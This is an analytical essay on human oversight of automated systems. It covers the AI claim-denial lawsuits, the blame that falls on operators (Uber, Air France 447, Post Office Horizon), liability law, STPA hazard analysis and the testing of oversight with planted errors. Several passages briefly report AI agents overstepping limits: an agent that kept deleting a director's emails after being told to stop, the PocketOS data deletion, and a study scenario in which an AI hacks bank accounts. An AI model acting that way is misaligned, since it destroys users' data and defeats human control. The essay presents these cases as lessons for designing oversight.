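News reports often repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter also gives the lawsuit's estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that were not appealed.

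Neither UnitedHealth nor Cigna had faced trial over these practices by late 2026. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The judge granted the families' requests at least in part in six of seven categories, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask to represent other patients in a class action, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

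The Cigna case is in a federal court in California. In March 2025, a judge let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2026, both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients file their request for a class action by 29 October and that Cigna respond by January 2027. The filing also mentions an existing trial date of 30 November 2027. The documents and testimony in these cases may eventually show how much freedom the reviewers had.

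### Where the operator's own responsibility begins

Operators make mistakes because of fatigue, bias and haste, and "human error" is an accurate name for those mistakes. But how often they happen depends partly on shift length, quotas, training and the freedom to disagree, all of which the employer usually decides. The operator is responsible for the rest, mainly for what they knew or should have known about their own work and could reasonably have changed.

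The endoscopists probably couldn't tell they were finding fewer adenomas, so it would be unfair to blame them for not correcting it. The Uber operator knew she was watching a show instead of the road, and could have put the phone away without penalty. A case manager at naviHealth who discharged a patient too early may have known it was wrong, but would have risked being fired for refusing.

A stricter view is that professionals must refuse to work in conditions that prevent them from doing the job properly. The argument is strongest for people whose signature has legal weight. A doctor who signs a denial on medical grounds implies that a doctor has considered the claim. If nobody has, the signature is misleading, and a deadline from the employer doesn't change that. Doctors have the training to recognise an inadequate review, and an insurer that needs their signatures would have to change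 its process if enough of them refused.

This applies well to the doctors who signed PxDx denials. Someone who submits 50 denials in ten seconds can't believe that they have reviewed them. The substitution test might still clear these doctors, because several of them signed tens of thousands of denials and a replacement would probably have done the same. But they fail Reason's foresight test, because any competent colleague would have seen that leaving files unread makes mistakes more likely. In the doctors' defence, Cigna's legal department had approved the system, according to a former official who helped devise it.

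Reviewers who insist on doing the job properly can be punished for working too slowly. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, found errors in files prepared by the company's nurses, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which avoided an almost certain denial. By her account, her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes. They put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020, after nearly 15 years at the company, that she might lose her job unless she worked faster.

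Day kept checking, which makes it harder to claim that reviewers under time pressure have no choice. But a duty that puts people's careers at risk is a lot to ask, especially of staff with less money and fewer job prospects than a doctor. The duty also can't apply to people who don't know that their attention or skill has declined.

A reviewer who refuses may not protect the patient either, since the employer can give the same file to a faster colleague. If the careful reviewers leave, the checks may get worse. Suppose two of ten reviewers each catch 80% of errors and the other eight each catch 20%. If they share the files equally, they catch 32% on average. If the two careful reviewers resign and the company replaces them with people like the other eight, the average falls to 20%.

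A reviewer could take the smaller step of refusing to sign files they haven't read and recording how many they send back. This would help the patient if the insurer then had to pay the claim or find time for a real review, but not if it could pass the file to someone else who would sign it.

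## Who is blamed when oversight fails

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators with limited control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. It can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how reporters cover an accident and how organisations divide up the work.

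### Why blame settles on the last person to act

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched itself off and the Airbus lost its automatic protection against stalling. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

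The French investigators cited the system's feedback and the pilots' training as well as the crew's responses. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned only much later that Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type. The pilots were partly to blame, since they made a basic mistake and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover.

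Operators attract blame partly because people can see what they did. After the Uber crash in Tempe, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the operator looking down just before the impact, but there was no footage of the meetings at which Uber decided how its software would brake.

Hindsight also makes the right action look obvious. Anyone who knows that a valve at Three Mile Island was stuck open will pick out the one hot pipe that showed this, but the crew had to notice it amid more than 100 alarms.

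An operator is also easier to charge or sue. A prosecutor can often prove what one person did in the last ten seconds before a failure, but may struggle to prove which of several hundred engineers and managers knew about a flaw. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this difficulty "the problem of many hands".

Rules can add to the effect. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators certify the autopilot as working properly if it hands over control with the required notice. If the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot has failed.

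Elish also describes an exception. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly, and its display suggested that it hadn't delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, but the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed in the first days after a sudden, public accident. But Elish chose a few well-known cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed, and she discusses public blame rather than legal liability.

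### What the human-error statistics count

People who blame operators often quote statistics, the best known of which is that human error causes 94% of car crashes. That figure comes from a short 2015 summary by Singh for the road safety regulator NHTSA, based on 5,470 crashes that investigators examined between 2005 and 2007.

The investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", which Singh describes as often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to the driver in about 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and couldn't tell in the rest. Singh warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

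If investigators count only the last failure before each crash, they will nearly always blame the driver, who is the last to act. Suppose that in 100 crashes the driver brakes too late, and that in 60 of them the junction also has a badly placed sign. Counting the last failure records only driver error, while counting everything that contributed also records bad signs in 60% of the crashes, and a road engineer can fix those.

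In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reclassified crashes from the same survey. It estimated that cars whose only advantages were seeing better than people and never getting tired or drunk would prevent about a third of crashes, so the 94% figure should not be read as the share that replacing drivers would prevent. The remaining crashes involved things like driving too fast for the conditions, which a machine would also do if its designers put speed first.

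People usually attribute 70% to 80% of aviation accidents to human error. In a 2000 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Shappell and Wiegmann wrote that human error "has been implicated in" that share of accidents, which is much weaker than saying that it caused them. They cited the figure to introduce a method for tracing a pilot's error back to working conditions, supervision and management.

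Car makers once benefited from the same way of counting. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that the industry explained crashes as isolated cases of reckless driving until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to the cars. Seat belts saved lives without requiring drivers to be more careful.

### Experiments on drivers and automated cars

Accident reports can't show whether people are biased against operators, because the operator may really have been more at fault. Experimenters can test for this bias by having the human and the machine make the same mistake.

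Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) did this with stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and another was supposed to step in if needed, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever it was. When both failed to swerve, participants blamed the human more, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
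|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Choices between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 points |

In the first study, a machine that was driving also got a lower rating when its backup was a person (57 points) than when its backup was another machine (68 points), although the error was the same.

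Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly, and that regulators should therefore set safety standards. The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. The study closest to an American jury pool found a gap of only 2.6 points, which would seldom change a verdict by itself.

A later experiment, reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to the substitution test. It told 250 people about a car that drove itself for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver had been watching the road, daydreaming or reading the news on the car's entertainment system, and in every version failed to prevent the crash. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but didn't blame them less for it. They blamed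 daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news. They blamed even fully attentive drivers far more than the car or its maker.

The participants seem not to have asked what anyone else could have done. However, the researchers deliberately asked about "responsibility" in a broad sense, so someone who gave the driver a high score may have meant only that taking over was the driver's job.

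People sometimes blame machines more than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI system more severely than its user when the user asked it to make money and it chose to hack bank accounts.

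These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine with a human driver, whereas Awad and colleagues' main finding concerns a machine and a human who share control and both fail. The user in the hacking story hadn't made an obvious mistake. An operator whose job is to catch the machine's errors is in the position that attracts the most blame, since an undetected error always looks like two failures, the machine's error and the operator's failure to catch it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) adds that people hold a human more responsible for a bad outcome if the teammate was an AI rather than another person.

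### Radiologists who disagree with the software

Doctors face a similar problem when software has warned them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed.

When the story didn't mention AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, the share was 50%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleeding but the radiologist disagreed, the share rose to nearly three-quarters.

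The jurors had some reason to be harsher, because a radiologist who gets a correct warning has more information than one who doesn't. But whether it was careless to reject the warning depends on how often such warnings are right. If four out of five are false alarms, a good radiologist will reject most of them and occasionally reject a true one, which is the only one the jury hears about. Telling jurors how often the software errs made them more lenient. When both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleeding, it reduced the share of jurors siding with the patient from half to a third.

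The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had looked both before and after, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes this as "almost 50% more likely", but the relative increase is 41%.

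Having a doctor read each case once without the AI and once with it may protect the doctor more than the patient. In the heart-sound trial, people who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the others, and possibly did worse. A hospital that adopts this routine for legal reasons should check separately whether it catches more errors.

The threat of blame can also distort oversight. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. If they defer to every warning, patients get unnecessary tests and the hospital pays for a second opinion that is never independent.

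These experiments are better evidence of people's first reactions than of verdicts. All the participants read short summaries and knew that nobody would go to prison or lose money. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and can learn about the employer's role.

### The prosecution of the Uber operator

In March 2019, a year after the crash in Tempe, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury later indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

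Chiodo and colleagues write that the operator bore both criminal and civil liability and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. They are right about the criminal case, but Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. The terms are confidential and a settlement isn't an admission of fault, but the operator did not face the family's claim alone.

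The substitution test only partly excuses the operator. Any competent colleague would have known that streaming a show while supervising a test car made an accident more likely, so a conviction for endangerment is defensible. That doesn't make Uber's part minor, since the company had cut the crew from two people to one, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked the videos of its operators.

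The test can also help in judging a company. In this case, the question is whether another competent company, knowing what Uber knew, would have done the same. Uber's earlier use of two-person crews is a good comparison. Even if the answer is no, a prosecutor needs more, because a crime usually requires proof of a particular state of mind, and responsibility for the decisions at Uber was spread over many people, whereas the operator's conduct was recorded on video.

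### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Britain's Post Office held people responsible for software errors on a much larger scale. From 1999 it made its branches keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, self-employed managers, ran most branches, and their contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences on the basis of Horizon data.

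Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had created such shortfalls and that the early version of the system was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

A subpostmaster could count the cash and check receipts, but couldn't inspect the program or the central records. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. A subpostmaster who couldn't explain one had to phone a helpline, and then pay, agree to pay later or sign accounts they believed were wrong. The branch couldn't keep trading without signed accounts. Jo Hamilton, who ran a shop and post office in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions and watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen.

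Even a fairly reliable system could have produced many false accusations. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and that Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 1,000 of these monthly accounts. That would be 144 false shortfalls a year across the country. Most subpostmasters would see none in a given year, and those who did see one couldn't tell that others had the same problem. Many later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had it. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared cases across branches.

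Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. When the volume appeared, prosecutors hadn't charged anybody at the Post Office or Fujitsu. By then, the government-funded compensation schemes had paid out about £1 billion, so taxpayers were covering most of the cost.

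Horizon is not strictly a failure of human oversight, since nobody had appointed the subpostmasters to check the software and they had no power to correct or stop it. They used it and, under their contracts, owed the money. But their monthly signature had much the same effect as an operator's approval, because it turned the software's output into a statement for which they could go to prison.

Under the substitution test, most of the convicted subpostmasters have a much stronger case than the Uber operator. Another honest manager in the same branch would have had the same shortfall and been no better able to explain it. Some did sign false accounts, but so did many others in the same position, to keep their shops open. The test can't clear everyone, since some of those convicted may have stolen money. Parliament accepted the risk of clearing guilty people in 2024, when it passed a law overturning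 the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group.

### Who can be made to pay

Civil law, which decides who compensates the victim, often treats employed operators better than public opinion does. In many countries an employer has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, so a victim will usually sue the deployer, which also has more money. Self-employed operators and people who use an AI agent at home have no such protection. A claim against the provider usually requires proof that the product was defective or that the company was careless.

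A court that finds several parties at fault can divide the damages in different ways. Suppose a victim loses €100,000, and the provider is 60% at fault, the deployer 30% and a self-employed operator 10%. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so the victim cannot recover €60,000 if the provider is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. This protects the victim better, but the operator could have to pay the full €100,000 despite being only 10% at fault.

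Juries may also blame the AI itself, which can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in invented cases such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. About a third gave some of it to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company that had deployed the AI, in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how one counts.

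That can be expensive for a victim. If 20 points move from the AI to the victim, an American state that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault will take €20,000 off the same €100,000. A state that denies compensation to any victim who is partly at fault will take off all of it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would partly protect victims, but because it includes users, it could also make a careless operator liable for the whole loss.

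Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car, known as the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally can't charge that person over how the car drives itself. The company behind the self-driving system answers to the regulator instead, and commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and loses the protection after failing to take over within the time the car allows. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

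The protection wouldn't have helped the operator in Tempe, because the Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to watch the road in order to intervene immediately. A safety driver in a test car has to do that, as does anyone using a system that requires constant supervision. The law therefore protects only people who don't have to supervise the car, and those who do remain under the ordinary rules for drivers. This gives companies a reason to build cars that don't depend on human supervision, but it also gives the operators with the hardest job the least legal protection.

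The European Union has concentrated on the provider. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.

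Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else made a mistake, such as failing to catch a machine's error. If defective software and a tired radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then pursue others under national law.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A European whose AI agent deleted family photographs could claim under it, but the owner of PocketOS, who lost business data, could not. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it excludes most of the harm from a score like SCHUFA's. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue those who use AI carelessly.

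Contracts may shift some of these costs back to hospitals and doctors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology experiments, told AJMC (2026) that he expects companies that sell medical AI to be better able to shield themselves from liability.

### Sharing liability as in the asbestos cases

Chiodo and colleagues want courts to hold several parties liable when nobody can tell which of them caused the harm. Their model is a group of British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. A worker might have breathed in the fibres at several companies, and doctors couldn't establish which exposure had started the disease. Under the usual rules, each employer could have avoided liability by blaming the others.

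The courts instead held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk. They sometimes divided the damages by time, so that an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30%. The Compensation Act 2006 then let a worker claim full damages from one employer, which could seek contributions from the rest. If the same approach were applied to human oversight, a provider might pay for biased training data and a deployer for exhausting shifts, even if nobody could prove which had caused the wrong decision.

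The comparison is useful but imperfect. The employers exposed workers to the same substance, and a court could measure the exposure in months. Biased data, a poor screen and a double shift have no common unit, so a court would have to estimate each one's share. The companies would also have better lawyers than the operator. Operators who were tired or badly trained also increased the risk, so the principle could make them liable too. To avoid creating a new scapegoat, a court would need to exclude anyone who passes the substitution test.

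### Explanation and attribution

The proposal responds to what Chiodo and colleagues call an unavoidable trade-off. The result of an involved interaction is easier to explain, but it is harder to determine who caused a failure because the human and machine influence each other at every step. In trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, the human's contribution is one clear act, but most of the machine's work stays hidden.

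More explanation can instead make it easier to attribute blame. In an invented example, a bank lends to people with a score of at least 600. An applicant who deserves 640 gets 560, because the program wrongly deducted 50 points and a loan officer gave two wrong answers that each lowered the score by 15 points. With a record of every step, an investigator can correct the program's and the officer's mistakes separately and find that the program's error made the difference. Correcting it raises the score to 610, enough for the loan, while correcting both of the officer's errors raises it only to 590. If the bank had kept only the final score and the officer's signature, the officer would have looked responsible.

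In the simple setups, attribution is clear only in that everyone knows who pressed the button. That person may have had the least influence on the result, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

Chiodo and colleagues' argument has some merit for longer exchanges. If a different answer would have led the machine to ask different questions, an investigator can rerun the program to see those questions, but the record doesn't show how the person would have answered them. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 sequences of answers, and the record covers one. The trade-off may therefore be real for a long, open-ended conversation with an AI agent, but it isn't inevitable. Chiodo and colleagues argue for it from their model and haven't tested it on investigators or courts.

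### The case for holding operators responsible

Blaming "the system" also has a drawback, because a system can't apologise, lose its licence or go to prison. If a failure has 20 contributing causes, each person involved can blame the other 19. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't be held accountable to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

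Taking responsibility away from the operator doesn't automatically give it to anyone else. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people dealt with ten critical situations while an AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. The number of options didn't affect how responsible participants held the AI or its developer, even when they had no choice.

Kroll and colleagues argue that investigators should generally assume that the people running a system acted in good faith and did their best with the information they had. That is a sensible starting point for finding out what to repair, since people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, but it can't settle every case. The doctors at Cigna who signed denials without opening the files knew they were skipping that step, and an operator who expects to be excused whatever happens has less reason to be careful. Chiodo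 and colleagues also make an exception for malicious or seriously negligent operators, though they add that designers should build in controls against such behaviour.

Holding one party responsible need not reduce another's responsibility. A court can convict an operator for ignoring the road and still find that the employer should never have relied on one person's attention. To judge the employer's part, the court needs to know who decided on the crew, the brakes and the alarms, and companies don't always record this. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act partly addresses the problem by requiring an identifiable company to be responsible for each self-driving system before the car goes on the road.

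## Designing and testing oversight that an operator can carry out

Investigators usually find the weakness in an oversight system after someone has been harmed. A company can look for it earlier by analysing the operator's job on paper and then testing whether people can do it.

### A hazard analysis of one loop

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that can be used while a design is still on paper. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats a person in the loop like any other controller. A controller acts on a process, receives information about it and chooses the next action based on its model of the process. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back.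 Next, they list each controller's actions, ask when each would be unsafe, and work backwards to the causes.

Suppose an AI agent tidies an office worker's files and may delete some of them. The loss to prevent is that of a file somebody still needs. The hazard is that the agent has deleted such a file and nobody can restore it. The worker controls the agent, the employer controls the worker through permissions and targets, and the provider decides what the agent displays.

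According to Leveson and Thomas, an action can be unsafe in only four ways. It can be missing, it can do harm when given, it can come at the wrong time, or it can last too long or end too soon. For the worker, the analysis might begin like this:

| Worker's action | Missing | Harmful when given | Too early or too late | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give access to a folder | No danger to files | The folder holds the only copy of something | Before the backup has finished | Access continues after the task |
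| Approve a deletion | No danger to files | The folder contains files somebody needs | Before the list of files has loaded | "Always allow" covers later tasks too |
| Press stop | The agent goes on deleting needed files | The agent is halfway through moving files, and some end up in neither place | After the last file has gone | Does not apply |
| Restore files | The deleted copies expire | An old version overwrites newer work | After the recovery period | The worker closes the program halfway through |

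Every entry in the table needs a context, because an action such as approving a deletion is usually fine. The table also shows that stopping the agent can do damage, which designers may overlook if they think of the stop button only as a safeguard.

The last step is to explain each entry. Suppose the worker approves the deletion of a folder that contains needed files, believing it to be empty. Leveson and Thomas regard such an explanation as unfinished until the analysts have worked out why the belief was wrong. The same approval can have several causes, and each calls for a different repair:

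| Cause | Why the worker approves | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The request repeats the agent's own description, "empty folder" | A separate program counts the files and shows the number |
| Timing | The request expires after ten seconds, and the agent then abandons the whole task | The request waits while the agent does other work |
| Authority | The employer counts finished tasks, and a refusal leaves one unfinished | The employer counts a justified refusal as finished work |
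| Workload | This is the sixtieth request of the afternoon, and the other 59 were harmless | The agent asks only about permanent deletions |

Analysts also look for cases where the worker takes the correct action but it has no effect. If "stop" is only a message that the agent has to interpret, as it was for the Meta director whose agent deleted her emails, the agent may carry on. A better stop button would cut off the agent's access to the files whether or not the agent cooperated.

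Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply a related method to an imaginary AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues examine each point where information passes between the controller and the AI. If the recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may start ignoring the AI or following it blindly. An investigator might call the first reaction distrust and the second overreliance, but a clearer recommendation could prevent both.

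STPA assumes the worst case. Analysts can't drop an entry because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail too, so a misleading request stays on the list even if there is a backup. Analysts can use the method to rank problems by how bad the loss would be, but not to estimate how likely they are. The evidence that it works better than older methods is thin. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of teaching slides that promotes the approach, cites controlled studies in which it found more possible causes, but finding more causes doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. Even if the four types of unsafe action are complete, the list of causes depends on what the analysts think of. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for finding causes, partly because newcomers get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

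### Testing with known errors

An analysis on paper still relies on guesses about what people will notice. A company can replace some of those guesses with measurements by planting known errors in ordinary work.

Airport security already does this with threat image projection, in which a computer adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a harmless bag. The screener then learns immediately whether they caught it. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) recommends the method for keeping people alert, but gives no figures for how much it improves detection. The paper was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, but it explains a technology and doesn't commit the EDPS to a policy. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands applied the same idea to users of an AI agent.

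A good test tracks an error until it is stopped or takes effect, because an operator who notices an error may still fail to stop it. In a hypothetical test, a company has an agent start deleting a folder of needed files 200 times over three months, using copies so that nobody loses anything. The folder's name appears on the worker's screen, and the worker can press stop.

| Stage | Occasions | Share of the previous stage |
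|---|---|---|
| The agent starts deleting | 200 | |
| The worker notices | 120 | 60% |
| The worker presses stop | 108 | 90% |
| The worker does so in time | 81 | 75% |
| The stop works | 77 | 95% |

The oversight therefore prevents about 38% of the losses (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.95). Each rate covers only the occasions that reached that stage, so the product is right even if the stages aren't independent. With 200 occasions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 45%.

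The separate rates are more useful than the total. If the workers noticed every deletion and nothing else changed, the company would prevent 64% of the losses. If instead every response came in time, perhaps because the agent waited a minute before deleting, the company would prevent 51%. The company should also count how often workers stop a harmless deletion, since a worker who stops everything would score well on this test.

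Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A test made up of obvious mistakes will make workers look better at catching errors than they are, and no test can include kinds of error that nobody has thought of. Frequent tests also make people more watchful. If real errors occur once in 10,000 cases and planted ones once in 100, workers have far more reason to look. If the company plants errors permanently, this extra alertness becomes part of the safeguard, but a two-week trial would overstate how well people perform once it ends.

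A projected weapon also tests only whether the screener notices it, because there is no real weapon in the bag to find. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where the searches failed rather than the scanners, managers would have needed to send in testers with dummy guns to test those searches. Managers should be careful about punishing staff for missing planted errors, because that would give them a reason to learn to recognise the tests instead of the threats.

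In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues also recommend measuring how often overseers detect wrong outputs and how often they override them. They suggest comparing designs and tracking long-term results, and they expect oversight to become effective only through repeated testing and revision.

Companies more often know how frequently people agree with the machine than how frequently they correct its mistakes, and the first is a poor substitute for the second. TechDispatch cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers kept the system's assessment in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they corrected the assessments that were wrong.

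### Changing the operator's job

The results of such tests can help a company choose a remedy. If operators fail to notice errors that look exactly like correct outputs, the obvious remedy is information that doesn't come from the machine, such as the recordings in the heart-sound trial. But in that trial, asking people to judge before they saw the AI's answer didn't improve their accuracy.

Adding a second reviewer is a common way to get an independent check. TechDispatch distinguishes reviewers who work one after the other from reviewers who judge the same case without knowing each other's answer. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers working separately catch 84% between them. But if only 60% of errors leave a sign, and everybody sees it, the second reviewer adds nothing. Reviewers who work in sequence may also rely on each other.

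Independence can also disappear without the company noticing. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

If people notice errors early in the day but not later, they may be getting too many requests. Passi and Singh recommend interrupting the user only at deliberately chosen points, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, this will help little unless people also read the remaining requests more carefully.

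Letting the machine decide when to involve a human is risky, because it may not flag the cases it handles worst. TechDispatch gives the example of Babylon Health, whose symptom checker missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks. A rule that referred only the cases the software rated as uncertain would not have sent a patient with an unrecognised heart attack to a doctor. Asking the operator about every irreversible action avoids part of this problem, since designers can often list those actions in advance.

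When operators respond correctly but too late, the best remedy is to make the action reversible, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. Reversibility also makes it safer to review decisions after they take effect, though somebody still has to find the mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, gets 1% wrong and reviews a random 5% of all its decisions. Even perfect reviewers will find only about five of the 100 errors. That can show that the machine has a problem, but it does little for the people affected by the other 95 or so errors unless the agency reopens their cases.

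Staffing for peaks shortens queues but leaves staff idle on ordinary days. Planners also have to allow for how long each kind of case takes. TechDispatch compares confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving with judging whether that driver is breaking the law. A company that bases its staffing on the first task will leave too little time for the second.

A person with enough time and information may still not be free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's group, but TechDispatch describes heavy workloads, little guidance on when to make changes, and local managers who discouraged or prohibited them. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, staff tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

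TechDispatch concludes that operators can use their authority only if they don't fear the consequences of overruling the machine. McClune similarly criticises the AI Act for requiring somebody who can override the system when many workplaces penalise that person. Neither cites an experiment in which protecting operators increased the number of errors they caught. The case for protection is still strong, because people can hardly use a right to refuse if they lose their jobs for using it. Employers could also remove a less obvious penalty, the extra work of disagreeing when only disagreements require a written explanation. Requiring operators to explain a random one in 20 of their approvals as well would make the work more equal.

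Chiodo and colleagues would go further and involve the operator throughout the task. Passi and Singh describe a practical form of this they call steering, in which the user sets the goal, limits and permissions before the agent starts. One question at the beginning, such as which folders the agent may delete from, could replace dozens of later requests. But involving users more could add to their workload, so a company should test steering with planted errors before adopting it.

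### Explanations and training

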